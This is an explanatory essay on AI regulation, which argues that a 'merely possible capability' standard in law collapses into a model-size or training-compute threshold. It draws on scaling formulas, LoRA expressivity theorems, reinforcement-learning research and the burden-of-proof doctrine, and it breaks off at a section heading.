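# Merely Possible Capability as a Legal Standard for AI, and Why It Reduces to Model Size or Training Compute

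## Three ways a law can say that a model has a capability

Merely possible capability is the broadest meaning that a law on artificial intelligence (AI) can give to the word "can". Under this meaning, an AI model has a capability if some amount of further training or modification, however large, could produce it. Narrower meanings require that somebody has seen the model do the task, or that a competent tester could get it to do the task with reasonable effort.

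The choice of meaning matters because many laws and proposals impose duties based on what AI models can do. The developer of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, might have to report it, test it, or keep it off the market. One argument against using the widest meaning in such a law, even though it looks like the cautious choice, is that almost any large model could learn almost anything with enough further training. The standard would then end up sorting models by size, which the legislature could have done directly by setting a size threshold.

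### Parameters, training compute and fine-tuning

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the model's size is the number of parameters it has. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of one family of models, divides training into pre-training, which is this next-token prediction, and post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

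Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication, for instance. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The formula leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the texts but is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, checked the formula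 on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters are counted. *ÜberWeb* (2026) still calls the formula, with that adjustment, the standard approximation.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens will serve as the example model. Its training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. These figures are realistic, since Microsoft's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* lists more than 15 trillion training tokens for a real model of the same size.

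Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data, and the same formula gives the compute it needs. Suppose someone fine-tunes the example model on 300 million tokens, very roughly the text of three thousand novels. That takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.002% of the compute used in the original training. So anyone with a copy of the parameters can alter the model with a tiny fraction of the compute it took to make. How much the model can learn from a run of that size varies with the skill.

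Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or light fine-tuning. It is hard to separate clearly from training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a distinction in principle, under which a capability is latent if prompting or steering brings it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Testing practice does not follow this distinction. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists fine-tuning alongside prompt engineering as an example of elicitation. Much of the legal difficulty arises because a small fine-tune might either uncover a skill or teach it, and a test score alone often won't show which happened.

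### Thresholds and proxies

A threshold is the point at which a rule's duties begin. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". A compute threshold sets that point at a fixed amount of training compute, while a capability threshold sets it at something the model can do.

Several compute thresholds exist or have existed, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the best known. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used 10^26 FLOP as a placeholder until an agency could write a better test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.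 The example model is above this threshold and below the other two.

Size and training compute can rank models in opposite orders. Among the models that *ÜberWeb* lists, Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters but took about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. DatologyAI trained its 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The smaller model used nearly eight times the compute, and only it exceeds the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

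Laws use training compute, measured in FLOP, as a proxy for capability. The Institute for Law & AI points out that capability is itself a proxy for risk. Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats it as at best an initial filter, because a small model may have harmful capabilities and a large one may have only benign ones.

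Capability thresholds are closer to the real concern, and AI companies have mostly chosen them for their own safety policies, but they are much harder to define. One of Anthropic's covers the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. It is unclear how much help counts as significant. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such policies, found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, on speeding up AI research, had a numerical definition. Even for that threshold, the company had not explained how it would do the measurement.

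### Three meanings of "can"

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a working definition from philosophers, under which a system has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses. The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. A system that does badly on a test has failed to perform, but it may still have the capability.

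A legislature must decide how much performance it requires before inferring competence. It must also decide whether to judge the model as it stands or the models that other people could make from it, which the philosophical definition does not cover. There are three possible answers.

A demonstrated capability is one that the model has already shown in a test or in use, so someone can prove it by producing a record.

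A reasonably elicitable capability is one that a competent evaluator could bring out with a stated or reasonable amount of effort. When the law states a limit on that effort, the limit is a training budget, meaning a maximum amount of further training, data, money or skill. The EU code describes such a limit in words and calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model.

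A merely possible capability is one that some further training or modification could produce, with no limit on how much. The budget has gone.

The three standards can be defined exactly in terms of cost. Let c be the cost to capability, the least further expense at which a given model reaches a given capability, and let B be the training budget. A capability is demonstrated if someone has already seen the model succeed, so c is known to be zero. It is reasonably elicitable if c ≤ B, and merely possible if c is finite. Small differences in wording can separate these standards, as Executive Order 14110 shows. Its main definition covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks. "Exhibits" refers to demonstrated capability, while "easily" sets a vague budget for modification. Without "easily", the definition would cover every merely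 possible capability.

Suppose a statute restricts any model "capable of" finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The official test has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 50, and the example model solves 12.

If the statute means demonstrated capability, the answer is no. The model falls short of the mark and the developer may go ahead.

If the law means reasonably elicitable capability, the regulator can't tell whether a model is covered without knowing how hard the testers tried. Suppose the statute sets a budget of 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, together with good tools and repeated attempts. If an evaluator uses all of it and the score rises to 41, still below the legal threshold, the law doesn't cover the model. A budget ten times larger might have raised the score past the threshold, so coverage depends heavily on the budget the statute sets.

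If the law means merely possible capability, the test is whether any training run could raise this model's score above 50. The scores of 12 and 41 hardly matter to that test. For a model of this size, some training run very probably could, and the developer can't show otherwise by collecting more low scores.

Modification can also go well beyond fine-tuning. Meta's team enabled Llama 3 to interpret images by attaching a separate image-processing network and a trained connector. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the team deliberately left the language model's own parameters unchanged while training the image connector. The text-only model had not demonstrated any ability to interpret images, but under the widest standard it had that capability all along.

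Under European law, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the change is significant. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative threshold for a significant change is one third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. The 300-million-token fine-tune is nearly 17,000 times smaller. A standard of merely possible capability has no such limit, so even the results of a modification large enough to give somebody else a provider's duties would count as something the original model "can" do.

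### The case for the widest standard

All this may make the standard sound like a drafting error. It answers some real problems, however.

Tests can miss capabilities that a model has. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the behaviour. Such omissions are common. Among the academic papers on reasoning models whose full text they audited, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Legislators therefore have good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that a model lacks a capability.

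Models can also improve after their release. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can keep training it, including with methods that did not exist when the official testers evaluated it. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could reuse one pre-trained model for a long time and raise its capabilities through post-training that adds almost nothing to total compute. The gains from such small amounts of training are uneven. When Meta's researchers added a little practice material late in pre-training, their 8-billion-parameter model's score on one set of mathematics problems rose by 24%, while their 405-billion-parameter model's score barely changed. Still, a law that fixes a model's status on the day of release will sometimes be wrong about that model a year later.

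If a law counts only demonstrated capabilities, developers have an incentive to test badly, because a weak evaluation finds fewer capabilities and so triggers fewer duties. To prevent this, the EU code requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", but someone then has to check the quality of the testing. A standard of merely possible capability removes the incentive, because a poor score doesn't reduce the developer's duties.

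Timing is another reason to prefer the wide standard. The Institute for Law & AI notes that capabilities generally cannot be measured until after training, so a rule based on measured capabilities cannot easily govern whether anyone should build the model.

These are good reasons to go beyond demonstrated capability, but it is less clear that they are reasons to drop the elicitation budget. A standard of reasonable elicitation with a generous budget would deal with lazy testing and many of the missed capabilities. Defenders of the widest standard can reply, with some force, that any budget written today relies on a guess about future techniques, and that the guess may be too low for models that cannot be recalled. Whether that justifies having no limit depends on what the unlimited standard does in practice.

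### The argument in four steps

The argument against the widest standard is a chain of four claims. None is obvious, and each could be wrong for a different reason.

1. Nearly every large model qualifies. With no limit on further training, a model with enough parameters could acquire almost any capability that a law might name. The claim would fail if large models had lasting gaps that no amount of training could fill.

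2. Nobody can prove non-possession, that is, show that a model lacks a capability in the sense the law uses. A developer would have to rule out every possible dataset and every training method, including those that nobody has invented. A mathematical limit on what a given model can do would be one way out, and a court willing to accept something less than proof would be another.

3. The only workable test left is size or compute. Officials still have to decide which models the law covers, and if test scores cannot clear a model, they will turn to something they can count. This claim is about how institutions behave, so the record of actual bills, agencies and courts bears on it more than any theorem does.

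4. So the standard adds nothing. If it gives the same answer as a parameter count or a compute threshold for every model that matters, a legislature could enact the number directly and save everyone the trouble. To defeat this step, a defender needs a class of models on which the two rules disagree, and on which the capability standard gives the better answer.

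## Why almost every large model meets the standard

What the widest standard requires of a model takes one line to write out:

model M has capability X if there exists some training t after which M performs X at the required level

If the standard sets no limit on training, the training procedure t may use any data, run for any length of time, and overwrite every parameter in the model.

Two models can have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections, and the same number of parameters, even if one is an expert at breaking into computers and the other was trained only on recipes. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so a large enough modification could turn the recipe model's list into the expert's. The recipe model can therefore become anything the expert can, and the standard has to treat them alike. The result depends only on architecture and size,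 not on what either model has learned.

The example model failed the imaginary statute's hacking test, even after fine-tuning. Suppose another company publishes a model of the same design and size that passes. Under the widest standard, the example model also has the capability, and always had it, even though nobody has changed it. An untrained network of that size, whose parameters are still random numbers, has it too. This objection came up in the debate over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill.

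Size still matters, because a network with few parameters can only compute so much. But this limit applies only if "modification" is read narrowly. If the word covers attachments of any size, and not just ones like Llama 3's image network, somebody could attach a very large model to a toy one and have the large model perform the task, so every model would meet the standard. The fairer reading keeps size fixed and lets everything else vary.

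### Every text is possible

An even weaker legal standard would count a model as able to produce a certain text if there were any chance of it doing so. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score and then converts the scores into probabilities, usually with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e to any power is positive, no token gets a probability of exactly zero, and neither does any sequence of tokens. Every model would therefore meet this standard for every text.

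The probabilities involved can be absurdly small. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and has learned nothing, so that it rates all of them as equally likely. It picks any given token with probability 10^-5. The chance that it writes one particular text of 1,000 tokens, about two pages, is (10^-5)^1000, or 10^-5000. There are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever see this model write that text, but the text is "possible" all the same. (Many programs that run language models discard the least likely tokens, which does make some texts impossible. That is a setting outside the parameters, though, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off.)

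In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random, whatever the input. It might therefore produce any answer a real language model produces. They conclude that it has very few abilities, because having an ability requires reliable success.

A pass mark excludes UNIFORM, because a model that types at random won't solve 50 tasks out of 100. No sensible regulator would therefore have to use the version of the standard that counts any non-zero probability of success. The version about training is much harder to dismiss. It requires reliable success only after the training, so a pass mark doesn't exclude a model that somebody could train to pass.

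### What the mathematics proves

A network's expressive power is the range of functions it could compute with suitable parameters. Theorists have known since 1989 that a big enough network can approximate practically any function if all its parameters can vary. But what an existing model can compute after restricted changes is more relevant to a law about modification.

Zeng and Lee (2023) answered this in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* for LoRA, the most popular method of fine-tuning with little compute. The parameters of a layer form a matrix with D rows and D columns, where D is the layer's width. LoRA freezes this matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, sized D × R and R × D, which are the only ones it trains. R is the rank of the change, and a small R leaves few numbers to train. With D = 8,192 and R = 16, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers per matrix instead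 of 67 million.

Their main theorem covers simple networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant called a bias to each result, and replaces negative values with zero. Call the existing model the frozen network and the model that somebody wants the target. Both have width D, and the frozen network has g times as many layers as the target (rounded down). Each layer of the target then has g frozen layers to imitate it. Multiply the matrices of those g layers together and subtract the product from the target layer's matrix. The rank of the difference, which is at most D, measures how much there is to correct. The condition is:

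R ≥ (the largest of these ranks) / g

If it holds, there are LoRA changes that make the frozen network's output exactly match the target's for every input in a bounded range.

Zeng and Lee prove this by constructing the changes explicitly. They raise the biases enough that no value is negative in any layer except the last of each group of g. The step that removes negative values then has no effect in those layers, so the group behaves like a single matrix. A change of rank R in each of the g layers can add up to a change of rank R × g in their product, which is enough to turn the product into the target's matrix.

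Suppose the frozen network has 40 layers of width 1,000 and the target has 4 layers of the same width. Then g is 10, and a rank of 100 is always enough. The changes contain 8 million trainable numbers, twice the 4 million in the target's matrices. Zeng and Lee prove that this works with probability 1 even when the frozen network's parameters are random, so the frozen network needn't have been trained.

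The theorem assumes that certain matrices are invertible, which is true of random matrices with probability 1. It also assumes that the trainer can change the biases. Zeng and Lee prove a similar result for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They show that LoRA can turn a transformer into any other of the same size using a rank of at most half the width. This result is for transformers without skip connections, the shortcuts that carry information past a layer in real transformers.

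In the worst case, LoRA uses a rank of half the model's width D. Its two thin matrices then contain 2 × D × D/2 = D² numbers, as many as the matrix they modify. The change is small only when the frozen model is already close to the target. What a model has learned therefore affects how large the change must be, but not whether a suitable change exists, and the widest standard requires only that one exists.

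The answer changes if only some parameters may be modified. Zeng and Lee also show that if a network's first layer is random and frozen, adjusting the later layers cannot make it match even a one-layer target. A law that counted only some kinds of modification could therefore distinguish between models of the same size, but the widest standard counts every kind.

The theorems show that a large network can become any other network of its size or smaller, but they don't show that some network of that size can find flaws in software. If a model of the same design already passes the test, then such a network exists. If no system has yet shown a capability, we can only guess whether a network with 70 billion parameters could have it. The claim that almost every large model meets the standard is therefore well supported for capabilities that comparable models already have, but weaker for capabilities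 that no system has shown.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A developer might also object that the theorems don't show whether training would produce the capability. Zeng and Lee say their results don't cover optimisation (whether training would find the right parameters) or generalisation (whether the trained model would do well on new cases). Their proof is algebraic and assumes the target's parameters are known. Somebody who wants a new capability usually has no target to copy. They have to collect examples, then repeatedly measure the model's errors and adjust the parameters slightly. The process can stall, or the model can memorise the examples without learning the skill.

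Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how wide this gap can be. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (going back to zero after nine). Each problem requires two to four operations in a row, including at least one of each. Qu prepared several versions of three small language models. The versions of each model differed only in the examples they had seen, and all of them then received the same further training by trial and error.

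One version of each model had learned both operations almost perfectly but had never seen them mixed. Before the further training, none of these versions solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Afterwards, two of the three still solved none, because the training had no successes to reinforce. The third, a version of Google's Gemma, rose to 48%. Qu found in the logs that it had solved 6 out of 2,000 practice problems at least once before the further training began, which apparently gave the training enough to reinforce.

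A few worked examples of mixed problems made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that had stayed at zero, reached a success rate of 45% after 100 examples and the same further training, and 99% with 300 examples. Versions that had learned only one of the operations needed more examples. They still solved nothing with 100, and reached between 17% and 40% with 300.

All the Qwen3-1.7B versions have the same architecture and size, so the widest standard gives them all the same status, even though identical training left one at 0% and took another to 99%. A standard that limited training to 100 examples would distinguish them.

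The difference between parameters that exist and parameters that training can find helps a developer less than one might hope. Even if a court considers what training would actually achieve, rather than which parameters exist, the standard still sets no limit on training. When one method fails, the modifier may add demonstrations, use a different method, or retrain from scratch, so one failed run doesn't show that further training would also fail.

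### How little training can be enough

The argument so far has relied on extravagant amounts of training, but some capabilities need very little. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 reasoning questions and cut them to 1,000 for fine-tuning. If each example with its worked solution ran to 10,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the set would total 10 million tokens, a thirtieth of the 300-million-token budget in the imaginary statute.

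*LIMO* (2025) generalizes this into a principle called "less is more". An earlier project, LIMA, had applied the principle to general alignment, the training that makes a model respond as its users want. *LIMO* extends it to complex reasoning, and says this took two more years partly because it needed better pre-trained models. On this account, a small dataset works because the model being trained is already good.

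By that explanation, a thousand examples can teach a model to use what it already knows at greater length and with more care, but they can't supply a large body of missing knowledge, such as a whole subject the developer kept out of the training data. Qu's results are consistent with this, since models that lacked one of the two operations needed more examples and still did worse.

Work in 2026 has also made it easier to predict where a little training will help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied further training to a model at various points in its pre-training. Its results suggest that the model's success rate before this further training, when it gets several attempts at each problem, indicates whether the training will help. This rate takes little compute to measure, so an evaluator with a fixed budget could use it to estimate roughly how much training a capability needs.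 The estimate doesn't matter under the widest standard, which counts capabilities that need a lot of training as much as those that need a little.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or surface them?

Researchers have long disagreed about how much reinforcement learning (RL), the trial-and-error training that Qu used, can add to what a model can already do. In RL, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve models at mathematics and programming. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, a developer could estimate roughly how far it could take a model by sampling repeatedly from the original, and the result would be evidence of a limit on at least one kind of training. That evidence is much weaker if RL can build new abilities.

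The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As k increases, the measure shifts from how reliably a model solves problems to whether it can solve them at all. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt almost always fails at pass@1, but has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained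 version at 128 attempts. To check that these later successes weren't lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on hard problems and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 that one original model had solved. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had slightly reduced the range of problems they could solve.

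Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) mentions in its survey of the dispute that even spurious rewards, which don't track correct answers, improved one family of mathematical models. Such rewards seem unlikely to teach mathematics, so the models presumably had the skill already.

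The replies mostly look at longer training or different tasks. ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested the idea on a small model they trained from scratch, so that they controlled everything it had seen. They trained it to shorten strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed, so it could only succeed by finding shortcuts.

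The original model never solved any of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers could check every step against the rules, and they found that early in RL training the model mostly became better at applying single rules. Later it began to merge several rules into one valid move and to reuse those moves on other problems. They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits.

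Models that use tools are another exception. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the RL-trained model's advantage grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw in mathematics. The paper attributes this to RL shifting the model towards those of its existing strategies that worked best, mainly in how it used the information it retrieved. The training therefore added a new ability if abilities are defined by the problems a model solves, but not if they are defined by the strategies it uses.

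The order of training also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that RL applied directly to a partly pre-trained model expands what the model can do, while RL after fine-tuning on worked solutions only strengthens abilities it already has. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. Qu goes further and argues that the question has no general answer, because the result depends on the state of the model when RL begins.

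That seems right, and it explains most of the conflict. The original models that Yue and colleagues studied could already solve many of the problems some of the time. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems that their model almost never solved, though it had the ingredients for solving them. It isn't surprising that RL had different effects from such different starting points.

The widest standard counts every kind of training, so it hardly matters who is right about RL. Yue and colleagues, who are the most sceptical about RL, also tested distillation, in which a weaker model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation improved the weaker model's results at every number of attempts, which they take to mean that it had learned new ways of reasoning. A limit on what RL can do therefore wouldn't necessarily apply to other kinds of training.

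### In what sense a model "can"

The trouble starts with the word "can", which has more than one sense. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis observes that he can speak Finnish and an ape can't, because he has the right larynx and nervous system. But he couldn't work as a Finnish interpreter, because he has never learned the language, and in that sense he can't speak it.

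Lewis sees no contradiction here. On his account, something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts. His speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his anatomy, but not with those facts plus his lack of training. He says either choice of facts is reasonable, as long as one doesn't waver between them.

A network's architecture and size correspond closely to Lewis's larynx and nervous system, and its learned parameters correspond to the lessons he never took. The example model can't pass the hacking test if the law holds its parameters fixed, but it can if the law holds only its architecture and size fixed. A statute that uses "capable of" without specifying which facts to hold fixed leaves that choice to whoever applies it.

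Philosophers still dispute Lewis's relativistic theory of "can", as Garrett and Joaquin (2026) note in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, and Garrett's own article in that issue gives counterexamples. Lewis's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with his never having learned it, so if compatibility were enough, he would be able to speak Finnish even if he had never learned it. His speaking Finnish is also compatible with many irrelevant facts, such as who is president. Garrett concludes that "not all compatibilities yield abilities". The widest standard makes much the same mistake, since it treats the mere compatibility of a network's size with a skill as the skill itself.

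Garrett also describes a later proposal, from notes found after Lewis's death. Under this proposal, someone is able to do something if there are no obstacles to doing it, and an obstacle is something that would prevent it and would still be there if circumstances were slightly different. This would sort cases sensibly for models, since a gap that 100 examples can close is hardly an obstacle, while one that takes trillions of tokens to close certainly is. "Slightly different" is vague, but a training budget would be one way to make it precise.

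The same literature also distinguishes generic from specific abilities. In Harding and Sharadin's example, "Jian can hit a home run" ascribes a generic ability to a baseball player, and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" ascribes a specific one. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its generic ability to write hate speech but lacks the specific ability to do so in that product. Both claims about Jian concern the player as he is now, whereas the widest standard's claims about a model are like claims about what Jian might do after ten years of coaching.

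The working definition, based on reliable success when a model "tries", comes from Harding and Sharadin. In practice, a model counts as trying to add 23 and 34 if its answer changes when someone changes the numbers and stays the same when someone merely rephrases the question. A model that answers 57 because its user told it to say 57 fails this test, even though 57 is correct.

On this account too, a model has a capability if there exist conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These are conditions such as the prompt or the method for choosing tokens. They don't include the parameters, because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture. They therefore count a fine-tuned model as a different model. What it can do may be evidence about the original, but the original can't automatically do the same things.

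On this view, a merely possible capability belongs to the other models that somebody could make from a model, not to the model itself. A legislature may have good reasons to regulate a model for what others could turn it into, as the law does with precursor chemicals. But it would then be regulating an ingredient, and how much more work the ingredient needs would matter a great deal.

### Would a line between eliciting and installing help?

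A natural fix would be to count only the capabilities that further training brings out of a model, not those it adds. This would exclude the recipe model and the untrained network, but fine-tuning would still have a legitimate use in tests. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training usually changes what a model tries to do more than what it would succeed at if it tried, so a small fine-tune that undoes that training uncovers a capability the model already had.

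It is hard to say where eliciting stops. A test of whether the original model ever succeeds unaided needs a limit on "ever", because every text has some probability. Sampling can't supply that limit because, as Qu points out, a finite number of attempts can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If a model succeeds once in a million tries on average, 1,024 attempts will all fail about 99.9% of the time. The Gemma model in Qu's experiment initially solved none of the test problems, then improved a great deal.

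Another approach is to test whether the model has the component skills. Qu proposes measuring both this and how often the model succeeds at the whole task, which distinguishes three situations. If the model sometimes succeeds, RL can amplify the skill. If it has the component skills but can't combine them, it needs help combining them. If it lacks some component skills, it needs to acquire them. This is a useful way to think about what a model lacks, but the measurements can be misleading. Some of Qu's models used an operation correctly within longer solutions but failed nearly every test of that operation alone. Qu also describes the boundaries as gradual and offers no principled way to choose the cut-offs.

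Harding and Sharadin doubt that there is a sharp line between fine-tuning a model and training a new one from its parameters. They argue that the two are the same process and differ only in degree. They suggest measuring how hard a capability was to elicit by the compute the fine-tuning needed. If that compute is tiny relative to the original training, the model probably had the capability already.

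A cap on further training is the most practical of the proposals, and it would keep the standard from covering almost every large model. Under a cap of 100 examples, or 0.01% of the original training compute, many large models would lack many capabilities, and an evaluator could find out which. But the legislature would have to choose the training budget, and the law would then cover reasonably elicitable capability instead of merely possible capability.

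## Why a developer cannot prove that a model lacks a possible capability

A developer that wants to keep its model outside a capability law has to show that the model lacks the capability. Under the widest standard, the developer has to show that no possible training would produce the capability, and failed training attempts can't prove that, however many there are.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper discusses strictly existential statements, which assert that something exists without limiting where or when. One example is "There are white ravens." Finding one white raven would prove it, but finding any number of black ravens would not refute it, because there might be a white one that nobody has found. Popper later gave the example that some finite sequence of Latin couplets makes the Devil appear if someone recites it in the right way at the right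 time and place. Failed recitations cannot refute this claim, because a different sequence, manner, time or place might work.

The claim "There exists some training after which this model finds software flaws" has the same form, with training data in place of the couplets. One successful training run would prove it, but no number of failed runs would refute it. Failed runs therefore can't prove that the model lacks this capability, because that would mean no training could produce it.

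A developer could not test every possible setting of a model's parameters, even though the number of settings is finite. If the example model stores each parameter in 16 bits, it has 1.12 trillion bits, which can take 2^(1.12 × 10^12) different settings, a number with about 337 billion digits. A theorem could rule out a capability without any testing, but the best candidates concern how much a network can store, and so depend on its size.

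Popper also noted that existential statements become testable once they are limited in space and time. Anyone can refute "there is a white raven in this cage" by looking in the cage. A training budget limits the search for a capability in the same way, but the widest standard sets no budget.

### Who has to prove it

When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose the statute names a skill that no AI system has yet shown. The regulator can't prove that some training would give the example model this skill, and the developer can't prove that none would. The law would therefore cover the same model if the burden were on the developer but not if it were on the regulator.

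If a model of the same design already has the skill, the regulator can point to it as evidence that the capability is possible. A developer that bears the burden of proof loses even if no such model exists, because it still cannot prove that the capability is impossible. Early versions of California's SB 1047 placed roughly this burden on developers in a provision called the limited duty exemption.

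Lawyers call a requirement of impossible proof *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. Courts tend to avoid it by shifting the burden of proof or narrowing what must be proved. The International Court of Justice shifted the burden in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), a case about a Guinean businessman whom Zaire had detained and expelled. Whoever alleges a fact must usually prove it. But when Guinea alleged that the authorities had not given Diallo the procedural guarantees he was owed, the court held that an applicant cannot generally be expected to prove such a negative fact. A public authority that followed the procedure can usually produce documents showing that it did.

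That solution works because one side has the records, but nobody has a record of every training run that anyone might attempt. A court could still require the regulator to produce a training run that gives the model the capability. This would be fairer to developers, but a model's status would then depend on how much the regulator could afford to spend looking for such a run, so the standard would include a budget after all, set by accident.

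The law on statelessness shows the other solution. The 1954 convention defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State", which read literally would require evidence about every country in the world. The handbook of UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency, limits the enquiry to countries with which the person has a relevant link, such as birth, descent, marriage or residence. Italy's Court of Cassation has taken the same view, reasoning that covering all countries would be a "probatio diabolica, since it concerns an absolutely indeterminate negative fact" (quoted by the Italian civic organisation Cittadinanzattiva, 2025). Proving that a model lacks a possible capability is harder, because nobody can list all the ways to train a model, while there are only about 200 countries to check.

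### What 300 failures establish

Failures do tell us something, and statistics can put a number on it. Suppose an evaluator gives the example model 300 independent attempts at a task, using the same prompt and tools each time, and it fails every time. If its true success rate on each attempt is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that probability to 5% and solve:

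p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

When a model fails every attempt in a test, the evaluator can put a 95% upper bound on its success rate of approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and works out what it means for AI safety tests. Ruling out a success rate of 1% at this level of confidence takes 299 attempts without a success, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995.

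Tests that find no harm are quite informative about common failures. Kaur argues against dismissing safety tests as worthless, and shows that when a harm should occur about once in 100 prompts, 520 prompts without any harm are stronger evidence than a single observed harm.

But the bound applies only to this model with the prompt and tools the evaluator used. It gives no information about the success rate after somebody changes the tools or retrains the model. Trying many different methods doesn't rule out the untried ones. If the evaluator picks 300 fine-tuning recipes at random from a catalogue of a million and none of them works, the bound is again about 1%, so nearly 10,000 recipes in the catalogue could still work. Under the widest standard, one working recipe is enough for the model to count as capable, even if that recipe isn't in the catalogue.

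Kaur also considers whether a model could produce a harmful output under any elicitation procedure. Failed attempts to elicit the output are almost as likely if the model could produce it as if it couldn't, so they barely change the odds that it could, however many there are. But if the test has a 1% chance of a false positive, one success that the evaluator can reproduce multiplies those odds by 100.

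### How misleading a low score can be

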